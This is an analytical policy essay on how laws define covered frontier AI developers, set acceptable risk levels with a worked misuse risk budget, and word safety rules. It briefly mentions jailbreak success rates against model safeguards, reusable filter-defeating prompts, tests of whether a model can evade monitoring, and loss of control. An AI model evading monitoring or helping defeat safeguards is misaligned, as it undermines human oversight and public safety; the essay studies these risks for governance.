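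This matters even for a company that SB 53 already covers. Training one model above 10^26 makes a company a frontier developer, but the duties to publish a transparency report at release and to report incidents apply only to frontier models. The company can therefore release a highly capable model below that threshold without either duty applying. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says relying on 10^26 alone left this summer's attack on Hugging Face outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), however, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the new bill's sponsor, calls it "unclear" whether the attack met the threshold for a report.

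Efficiency gains are the main reason frontier models can stay below a compute threshold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines these gains as reductions, through better algorithms or data, in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that this compute halves every six to eight months, but considers them misleading, partly because they mix gains in training with gains in running models. At the estimated rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. This calculation illustrates how a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but it does not reliably predict when.

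Much of the computing used to develop a model is also not counted. Developers run large numbers of experiments to find a good training recipe, and they use existing models to write training data for new ones. SB 53's definition mentions neither. It also leaves out computing used after training ends. A model can solve harder problems if its owner lets it reason for longer or runs hundreds of copies together, so the same weights can become more dangerous with no increase in training compute. According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might remain at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 operations, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

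Cheaper chips create the opposite problem, because each year more companies can afford to cross a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed such a threshold by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it would keep the number manageable but would also exempt the efficient models that Anthropic describes.

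Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a compute threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers. McCandlish expects this to affect his own company more than most others, because he believes it trains more efficiently. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects that the threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models and would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic disclosed that a frontier model had taken under 10^26 operations, less than ten times the proposed threshold, which weakens Sacks's comparison. His other warning, that a bill with this threshold "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", holds up better. It comes from an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond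 Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Given the forecasts of model numbers, a low compute threshold needs a second test to protect small companies.

### The size of the company

SB 53 uses revenue as that second test. Its stricter duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are included because a large company could otherwise avoid these duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no revenue. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators raised the figure from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns, and also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill.

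Revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory can build, although it is easy to verify from a company's accounts. A research company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it has any customers. Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would cover such companies by using a spending threshold instead. Some of its duties would apply to every frontier developer, and the strongest to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. It would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*.

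Suppose the developer of the hypothetical model has $50 million in revenue and spends $300 million a year on frontier research. If this is its largest model, SB 53 does not apply to the company. AB 1 would place the company in the strictest tier. The EU's duties for the most advanced models would apply as soon as the company offered the model in Europe, regardless of the company's size.

| Law or bill | Line for models | Line for the stricter company tier | Status in December 2026 |
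|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, with exceptions by decision | None | In force |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | In force |
| AB 1 | 10^25 | Over $100 million a year on frontier research and development | Introduced 7 December |
| SB 27 | 10^25 | Over $1 billion on frontier research and development in 12 months | Introduced 7 December |
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 and over $100 million in training cost | None | Vetoed in 2024 |

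SB 27, a companion bill, would limit how much computing the largest developers devote to improving AI. Its spending threshold is ten times higher than AB 1's (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). The difference makes sense because a cap on research costs a company far more than a report does.

One weakness of measuring spending is that companies decide how to label it. For example, a company could label an engineer's work on making a model faster as either research or product maintenance. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, address a similar problem in rules that would limit the computing used to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to escape it, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that matters. The simplest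 option they consider is to count everything an AI company does. That would be too crude for a limit on research, but it might work well enough for deciding which companies are large.

Using several indicators can also prevent evasion, because a company could not avoid coverage by rearranging one set of accounts. A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would treat a company as large if it met at least two of four conditions, which are a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than $500 million in revenue from AI products.

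SB 1047 instead measured the cost of the individual model, and its history shows how soon a fixed sum can leave out leading models. According to a note on Willison's blog (2025), Anthropic said early in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7, then one of the leading models, was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If Newsom had signed the bill, Sonnet 3.7 would have fallen below both its compute and cost thresholds within months. In his veto message, Newsom had warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that a rule for large ones could give the public a false sense of security.

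### Measuring what a model can do

If the concern is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the most direct approach is to test for that ability and regulate the models that have it. Such a rule would not go out of date when training became cheaper. It would also exempt large models that pose little danger.

Test results are available only once a model exists, and by then the developer may already be using it. The tests also become less useful over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models score so well that the test no longer separates them. The paper proposes a statistical method that places models and tests on a common scale, even when the models took different tests, but new, harder tests are still needed to compare the most capable models.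 The evaluation group METR has had a similar problem with AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' abilities in this field are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training, so a lower figure is better. It sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

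Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits, chiefly that it does not reflect the capabilities that reinforcement learning adds. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, and o3 was barely lower at 0.902, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on a capability index that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through the more capable o3. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers do not pay for low loss, but they would lose business if they weakened their models' general abilities.

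Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A statute should use compute or spending to determine who has to run tests, and the results to determine which further duties apply. The compute threshold can then be low, because a developer with a harmless model would only have to pay for the tests.

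### Letting a regulator decide

The AI Act presumes that its rules for the riskiest models cover any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer above this threshold can argue that its model does not pose the risks that the rules are meant for, and Kodama and Chen note that the European AI Office can grant a waiver. The Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists criteria for this decision, including the model's size, its training data, its test results and how many businesses and people use it. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

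Designation lets officials cover an efficient model that falls below every numerical threshold. It also makes the rules less predictable, because a company may not learn that the stricter duties apply until it has built the model. Officials need enough information to know that the model exists, and they could abuse the power to single out companies for political ends, as civil libertarians fear.

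California's legislators removed from SB 53 a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions by regulation. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). Only the legislature can adopt those changes. This keeps the decision with elected representatives, but Anthropic's disclosure came less than a year after the law took effect, and changing the number now requires a bill.

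### Rules that follow the use

A small, cheap program can reject qualified job applicants or deny someone a loan. A compute threshold would not cover such a program, and should not, because the harm comes from where an organisation uses it. The AI Act covers these systems through its high-risk category, which has two parts. The first is standalone systems used for sensitive purposes in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), policing, migration, and justice and elections. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in products that already need approval under EU law, such as medical devices and lifts.

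The duties for both parts have been postponed. The rules for standalone systems were due in August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the rules for AI inside regulated products have moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point. Until the new dates, a European employer's recruitment software can be on the high-risk list but not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

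Covering AI systems by use places the requirements where the harm occurs and exempts a spelling checker, even if it runs on the same model as a system for screening asylum claims. But someone has to keep the list of uses current, and a general-purpose model has no particular use when it leaves the laboratory. A bank that buys access to such a model can check how it treats loan applicants but cannot find out whether it would help someone else attack a power station.

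### Developers in other countries

A government can set conditions for foreign companies that sell to its residents, even though it has no inspectors in their laboratories. The AI Act applies to providers outside the EU if they supply systems to the European market or if someone in the EU uses the output. Without the second condition, a French employer could have a company in Texas rank job applications using software that European rules didn't cover. The Act also requires foreign providers to appoint a representative inside the EU, so that officials have someone to hold to account.

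California's definition of a frontier developer covers any "person" who trains a large enough model, with no mention of where. In practice, the state can collect a fine only from a company with assets or customers within its reach. The proposed ballot initiative is narrower, covering companies that have their main research site or at least 100 frontier AI staff in California. This kind of rule is easy to enforce against local companies but gives them a reason to move, while a rule based on sales applies wherever a company's engineers work.

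A country's power to regulate developers through market access depends on how much they want its market. Few large companies would give up the EU's consumers, but if a smaller country required months of testing, developers might launch elsewhere. Control over market access also gives a country no power over a model that a foreign laboratory doesn't release. Some proposals for international agreements would fill this gap by monitoring the large computing clusters that frontier training requires. backslashN interprets Anthropic's disclosure as a problem for these proposals, because if a frontier model needs fewer operations than expected, a developer could train one on a cluster too small to be monitored.

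## Setting the level of risk that is acceptable

After defining which developers it covers, a law must specify how safe their models have to be. Suppose testers attack a model's biological-weapons filter 1,000 times and get through 10 times. The developer could cite the 99% success rate even as critics object that the model gave help with a weapon ten times. Without a stated limit, an inspector has no basis for passing or failing the model. California's SB 53 specifies how bad an event must be to count as catastrophic, but describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps and listed the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk first.

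### The levels that developers set for themselves

For now, developers mostly decide what level of risk is acceptable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic and the chipmaker NVIDIA. All of the policies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all set such thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but define them differently.

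| Developer and version | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons | Significantly helps skilled, moderately funded teams to make new weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "High": gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | "Critical": lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people |
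| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No second critical level |

The acceptable level of risk depends largely on words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", none of which is defined by a number. Google comes closest to a number by referring to expected harm, which is the chance of an event multiplied by its size, but it publishes no figure for either. The companies also disagree with the law about what counts as severe. OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so an attack that killed 200 people would be catastrophic under California law but fall below OpenAI's threshold.

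Models need safeguards that match their level. OpenAI requires them before release for "High" models, and during development as well for "Critical" models. It treated GPT-5 as "High" for biological and chemical risks, so it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitored conversations in real time and acted against suspicious accounts (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Google DeepMind aims to keep any remaining risk "at acceptable levels" (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Its own announcement promises "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025), but the company decides what is acceptable.

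A developer can also weaken its own commitments. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional promise and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. The companies can reasonably argue that holding back alone loses them customers without making the public much safer, but that is also an argument for someone else setting the limit. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for clear standards and a fair procedure to restrict or pause a model's deployment when its developer violates them.

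The EU's Code of Practice lets developers set the level of acceptable risk but requires them to justify their choices. It names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each, a company that signs must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The company may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk itself. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in its testing. It must reduce any unacceptable risk before going ahead.

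OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this structure, with a "risk acceptance determination" and tiers for the same four dangers. Smaller companies can start from a template that METR (2025) based mainly on the Code. METR warns that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". The same warning would apply to the Code, since a company can argue well for a lax tier.

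### Hazard levels set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an American policy paper, proposes that the federal government define the levels of risk. The paper names no author or organisation, so readers cannot tell whose interests it reflects. Under the plan, the standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write a common scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

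The paper uses two existing scales as its model. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by the damage an accident could do if nothing contained it. An accident could seriously harm people beyond the site in Category 1, people across the site in Category 2, and only people close by in Category 3. For most facilities, the category depends on how much radioactive material is in the building. Under the department's 1992 standard, about 8 grams of plutonium-239 put a facility in Category 3 and about 900 grams put it in Category 2. The second scale is the set of biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention helps define. They run from 1, for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, to 4, for agents such as the Ebola virus, which staff handle in air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets.

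The nuclear categories rank the hazard before safeguards, which is worth copying because it stops an operator from getting a lower category by citing its own precautions. Measuring the hazard is harder for AI, and six months is a short time to work out how to do it. An inspector can weigh plutonium, but there is no similarly direct measure of a model's ability to help a terrorist, and tests may understate that ability because someone may later find a better way to prompt the model.

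The paper also overstates its biological precedent a little. The federal biosafety manual is advisory, and laboratories have to follow it mainly because of funding conditions and separate regulations on the most dangerous agents. A hazard level, like a company's own tier, determines which safeguards a model must have but not how often they may fail.

### Numbers from nuclear power and aviation

Regulators in older industries have set numerical goals for acceptable risk. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. That risk was about 1 in 2,000 a year, so the goal allows an added risk of roughly 1 in 2 million a year. The commission also uses working targets for each reactor of a yearly chance of serious core damage below 1 in 10,000 and of a large early release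 of radioactivity below 1 in 100,000. With a hundred reactors exactly at the core damage target, serious core damage would occur about once a century.

For airliners, American and European guidance limits the probability of each failure that would destroy the aircraft to about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators started from experience, which suggested one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth of these due to faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave a combined limit of one in 10 million per flight hour for all such faults. They then assumed that a design has about 100 potentially catastrophic faults and divided the limit equally among them.

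Britain's Health and Safety Executive has a limit closer to what an AI law would need, because it covers accidents that kill many people at once. In 2001 the agency proposed treating the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people was greater than 1 in 5,000 a year.

The American nuclear goal also illustrates how a limit can be set by comparing the new risk with one that people already live with. A pandemic as deadly as that of 1918 comes perhaps once a century, or 1% a year. If AI could increase that risk by no more than a thousandth of its current level, the limit for the whole industry would be 1 in 100,000 a year. Such comparisons are easier to explain to the public than a bare number, but the limit depends heavily on which risk is used for comparison. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about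 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those that others impose on them. People do not choose the risk of catching an engineered disease, even if they use chatbots every day.

The analogy with reactors and aircraft fails in several ways. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times, and airliners of one design fly for decades, while developers replace a frontier model within months. An AI model, unlike a valve, can also look for ways around the safety system. An attacker who finds a prompt that defeats a filter can reuse it and post it online, so failures come in clusters. That undermines the standard calculation that two barriers that each fail 1 time in 100 fail together only 1 time in 10,000, which assumes that the failures are independent. Distance and physics limit the damage from a crash or a reactor accident, but an engineered disease can spread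 anywhere.

Even with better evidence, nuclear and aviation estimates have gone wrong. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and at least five had suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one per 3,000 reactor-years, three times the American target, although most of these reactors were outside the United States. In aviation, Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as a "major" failure, two grades below "catastrophic". Two crashes involving the software killed 346 people. The one-in-a-billion limit gave no protection because Boeing, which had to meet it, had also made the assumptions that kept the fault out of the strictest category.

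### A worked risk budget

An AI limit could follow the same steps as the aviation one. Suppose society tolerates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass-casualty event caused with AI help, and six developers share this budget equally. Each gets 1 in 60,000, or about 1.7 × 10^-5. Suppose also that each developer's models face 20 serious attempts a year to obtain help with such an attack, and that an attacker who gets the help succeeds 1% of the time. The highest tolerable failure rate for the safeguards is then:

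failure rate = tolerated yearly chance ÷ (developers × attempts per developer × chance of success once helped)

The limit is 0.0001 ÷ (6 × 20 × 0.01), or about 1 in 12,000. At this limit, the six companies together would give a serious attacker the help he wanted about once a century, and one in a hundred of those attackers would succeed. All the inputs are invented, so we should check how the result changes when each one changes by a factor of ten.

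| Input changed tenfold | If the change loosens the limit | If the change tightens it |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated yearly chance (1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000) | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Attempts per developer (2 or 200) | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Chance of success once helped (0.1% or 10%) | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Attempts and success together | 1 in 120 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| All three together | 1 in 12 | 1 in 12 million |

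The limit varies by a factor of a million between the loosest case and the strictest. For comparison, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that an attack breaks a model's safeguards in one attempt. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For biological weapons, it was 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Even 1.4%, or 1 in 71, is about 170 times the limit in the starting case.

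Gray Swan measures something different from the failure rate in the formula, though. Its attacks come from public contests to break models' safeguards, and many would-be terrorists are less skilled at this than the contestants. A broken safeguard produces a harmful answer, which may fall well short of the help a terrorist needs. Developers can also ban an account that keeps trying. But a determined attacker will try more than once, and if a serious attempt consists of 50 independent tries, the limit per try falls to about 1 in 600,000.

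If we still take the measured rates at face value, both models fail to meet the limit even when the numbers of attempts and successes are ten times lower than assumed. They pass only in the loosest case, where society also tolerates ten times more risk. Within this range, whether they pass depends on how much risk people will accept, which no test can determine.

Dividing the budget equally is the weakest part of the example. A seventh developer would shrink every company's share, and attackers can go to whichever company has the worst safeguards. If one company's safeguards always failed, its 20 attempts a year would produce 0.2 successful attacks on average, 2,000 times the annual budget for the whole industry. A risk budget can therefore work only if it binds every developer whose models are capable enough to help an attacker.

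### Guesses, and who should make them

The obvious objection is that these numbers are guesses. Intelligence agencies may have some idea of how many people seriously try to build biological weapons, but there have been too few attacks to estimate how often AI help would lead to success. Multiplying guesses gives a result that looks rigorous, so officials may trust it too much. A company could also choose estimates that favor it. If it set two of them ten times too low, its own limit would become a hundred times looser.

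A regulator who states no limit still accepts some level of risk. The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the risk that a given safeguard failure rate implies. If all six developers had safeguards that failed 1.4% of the time, the starting assumptions would imply 6 × 20 × 0.014 × 0.01 successful attacks a year, or about one every 60 years. Anyone who finds that figure absurd has to explain which input is wrong and by how much. Debating the inputs is more productive than debating whether safeguards are "robust", and new evidence can partly settle the debate about inputs.

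This reply is convincing for misuse, where the inputs refer to things that someone could count. It is much weaker for loss of control, because nobody knows what would qualify as an attempt when the danger comes from the model itself, and there are no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. Hazard levels with fixed safeguards are probably the more honest approach there, even though they leave the remaining risk unstated.

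For misuse, the American nuclear goals are a possible model for using uncertain numbers without treating them as exact. The commission adopted the goals as policy for judging whether its regulations were strict enough, and reactor operators do not have to prove directly that they meet them. An AI law could likewise state a tolerated risk and have a regulator translate it into hazard levels and required safeguards, publish the assumptions and revise them as evidence arrives. This would also reduce the need to show directly that safeguards fail less than 1 time in 12,000, which would take tens of thousands of tests.

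The formula also helps determine who should decide. Security and biology experts are best placed to estimate the attempts and the chance of success, and testers can measure how often safeguards fail. But the tolerated chance is a judgement about what the public should accept in return for the benefits of AI. Developers have no special expertise in making that judgement, and they profit when the tolerated chance is set higher.

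In China, the state standards committee TC260 has taken on part of this work. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes principles for grading AI risks, although the framework is guidance. In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that includes Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for a law that would empower the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. Microsoft, a large developer, now agrees with much of this. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for governments to establish safety standards and keep authority over the requirements. It also calls for a debate about banning the most dangerous capabilities. Such a ban would avoid arguments over probabilities, but legislators would still have to define each capability and decide what level of it to prohibit.

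Three bills in Congress would divide the decision about acceptable risk differently. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" a legal term. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Representative Lori Trahan's office, licensed private verifiers would assess whether the largest developers achieve those levels. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the July text, has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that the bill contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before each release of an advanced model and would also rely on independent verifiers.

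The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, goes furthest in giving the decision to government. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. As Hashim and colleagues point out, the secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably each release several new models in that time, under limits they set themselves.

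## Wording the rule: published plans, fixed measures or measured results

Once a government has decided how much risk to accept, it must turn that decision into a duty that a developer can follow and an inspector can check. It can make the developer publish a safety plan and keep to it, name the measures the developer must adopt, or require a result and let the developer choose how to achieve it. California and New York rely mainly on published plans, and the EU combines all three forms. California's governor now wants the state to write the standards itself.

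### Publishing a plan

Under SB 53, a large developer's published framework must describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". New York's RAISE Act works much the same way, though Kodama and Chen note that it requires more detailed frameworks.

An inspector can check that the framework is online, covers the required topics and gives a reason for any recent change. Comparing the framework with what the company does is harder. If the company commits in its framework to having two employees approve every copy of the weights, the inspector can ask for the approval records. A missing record is a violation that can cost the company up to $1 million.

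But if the framework promises only "industry-leading protections, as appropriate", there is no particular record to ask for, and the company could guard its weights badly without clearly breaking its promise. The fines encourage vague wording, because each specific promise is another that the company can be fined for breaking. SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague promise is rarely false.

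*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the same law against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment. Unlike ARI's objection, that score depends heavily on the choice of principles.

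California chose this form knowingly. The Assembly's analysis said the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* attributes the choice to a preference for disclosure over direct controls. Plans also suit a field in which companies build their systems differently. A regulator could make plans much less vague by requiring every commitment to state who does what, by when, and what record they keep. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make.

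### Naming the measure

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, contained a typical fixed measure. It would have required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model, according to the bill's summary on the tracking site LegiPlex. An inspector could check this by ordering a drill and timing it, which takes little expertise in AI and doesn't depend on the company's own account.

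A company could still comply on paper by installing a working switch that only one executive is allowed to use, even if that executive is often unreachable and would lose a lot of money by using it. The bill's definition of a full shutdown also covered only models under the developer's control, so a full shutdown could have left a stolen copy running.

The measure itself may also turn out to be wrong. In the early 2000s, the American standards agency NIST encouraged organisations to make people change their passwords regularly. Many employees just added a digit to the old password, and attackers could easily guess the new one. In 2017 NIST advised against routine changes, but by then many contracts and audit checklists required them, so auditors were in effect marking companies down for following the better advice.

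### Stating the result

American aviation rules require every catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", the wording behind the one-in-a-billion limit. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a commentary by Henry Papadatos, who gave feedback on the EU's code, recommends that future AI rules set explicit limits of this kind. Aircraft manufacturers can choose how to meet the limit, so the rule did not need rewriting when software replaced cables and pulleys. An inspector checks the manufacturer's safety analysis, so an aircraft can comply only on paper if that analysis is wrong, as happened when Boeing's assumptions kept the 737 MAX's faulty software out of the strictest category. The rules therefore also require that no single failure be catastrophic, which an engineer can check against the design without estimating a probability.

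The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 is the closest AI legislation has come to a result rule. It prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amendments of March 2026 removed this clause. The clause would have covered dangers that no list of measures anticipated, and it might have deterred a reckless release. But it gave an inspector nothing to measure. Before a disaster, the company and the state could have disagreed about what was unreasonable with no way to settle the question, and afterwards a court would have decided with hindsight.

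Adding a number and a test would make such a clause checkable. But a developer that knows the test can train its filter on the attacks in that test until the filter passes, while it remains just as weak against other attacks.

The best wording for a rule depends on what an inspector can observe. Fixed measures suit precautions that are easy to check and known to work. Measured results suit harms that someone can measure before they happen. Published plans are the fallback when neither is possible, as is still the case for much of the risk that a model will escape human control.

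### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act gives developers of the most advanced models four broadly worded duties: to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. CSIS notes that legislators left the details of how to comply to the Code of Practice. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which has ten commitments, is the most detailed specification that any government has adopted for frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the drafting, and more than a thousand people and organisations commented.

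| Commitment | What a company that signs must do |
|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Write a safety and security framework, keep it current and give it to the European AI Office |
| 2. Risk identification | Examine the Code's four named dangers and look for others |
| 3. Risk analysis | Test the model, trace how it could lead to harm, and estimate the probability and severity |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Compare the risk with tiers chosen in advance and decide whether to proceed |
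| 5. Safety mitigations | Build safeguards that withstand people trying to defeat them |
| 6. Security mitigations | State which attackers it will keep out, and protect the model accordingly |
| 7. Model report | Explain to the AI Office how it applied the framework to each model and why the risk is acceptable |
| 8. Responsibility | Put named people in charge of risks, fund their work and let staff challenge decisions |
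| 9. Incidents | Track serious incidents and report them |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records, and publish summaries where these help to assess or reduce the risks |

A company repeats commitments 2 to 5 until the risk is acceptable. AI Frontiers considers the third commitment a major advance, because most companies had only compared test scores with capability thresholds and had not estimated the chance of actual harm. However, a company may give this estimate in words alone, such as "low".

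The Code uses all three forms of rule. Its framework is a published plan, at least in summary. Hiring independent outside evaluators is a named measure, and the Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days with the model before release. The security requirement is closer to a rule about results. The company chooses which attackers to defend against, but must include insiders and non-state outsiders. An appendix lists specific protections but sensibly lets companies replace most of them with others that achieve the same objective.

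Companies must use outside evaluators unless they cannot find qualified experts or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The second exception gives developers who want to release quickly a reason to describe a new model as a minor update. Industry representatives argued that even this weakened duty went beyond the AI Act, while Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

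### Who has signed, and what the others must show

Under Article 55 of the Act, companies that follow a harmonised European standard receive a "presumption of conformity", which means that regulators assume they comply with the law. Until such a standard exists, companies can rely on the Code to show compliance. AI Frontiers slightly overstates the reward for signing the Code by calling it a presumption of conformity, since the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

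The list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

The Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, expect a company that hasn't signed the Code to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's. If Meta tested a model only in-house, it would have to point out the lack of outside evaluation and explain what provided equal assurance.

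### What technical standards add

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A company and an inspector could read that phrase carefully and still disagree about whether a system passes. A good technical standard settles the question by specifying what to test, how to test it and what score is enough.

For encryption, an American agency can require its suppliers to use products validated under FIPS 140, a federal standard for encryption modules. Accredited laboratories test the modules and NIST publishes the certificates, so an inspector only has to look up the certificate number and confirm that the supplier uses the product as certified. If the agency merely told suppliers to "encrypt data properly", it would have to judge every product itself.

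Many AI standards cover how a company manages risk. National Law Review advises companies covered by SB 53 to align their frameworks with NIST AI 600-1 or ISO/IEC 42001. The NIST document lists voluntary actions for managing the risks of generative AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for management systems, so a certificate shows that a company has a process for handling AI risks but is little evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous. A law that refers to such a standard makes the company's paperwork easier to check but doesn't give the inspector a test of the model.

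Europe's standards for high-risk AI are late. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025. That month the two bodies also adopted faster procedures to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. A finished standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The request also left out general-purpose models, which is why the Code matters so much for them.

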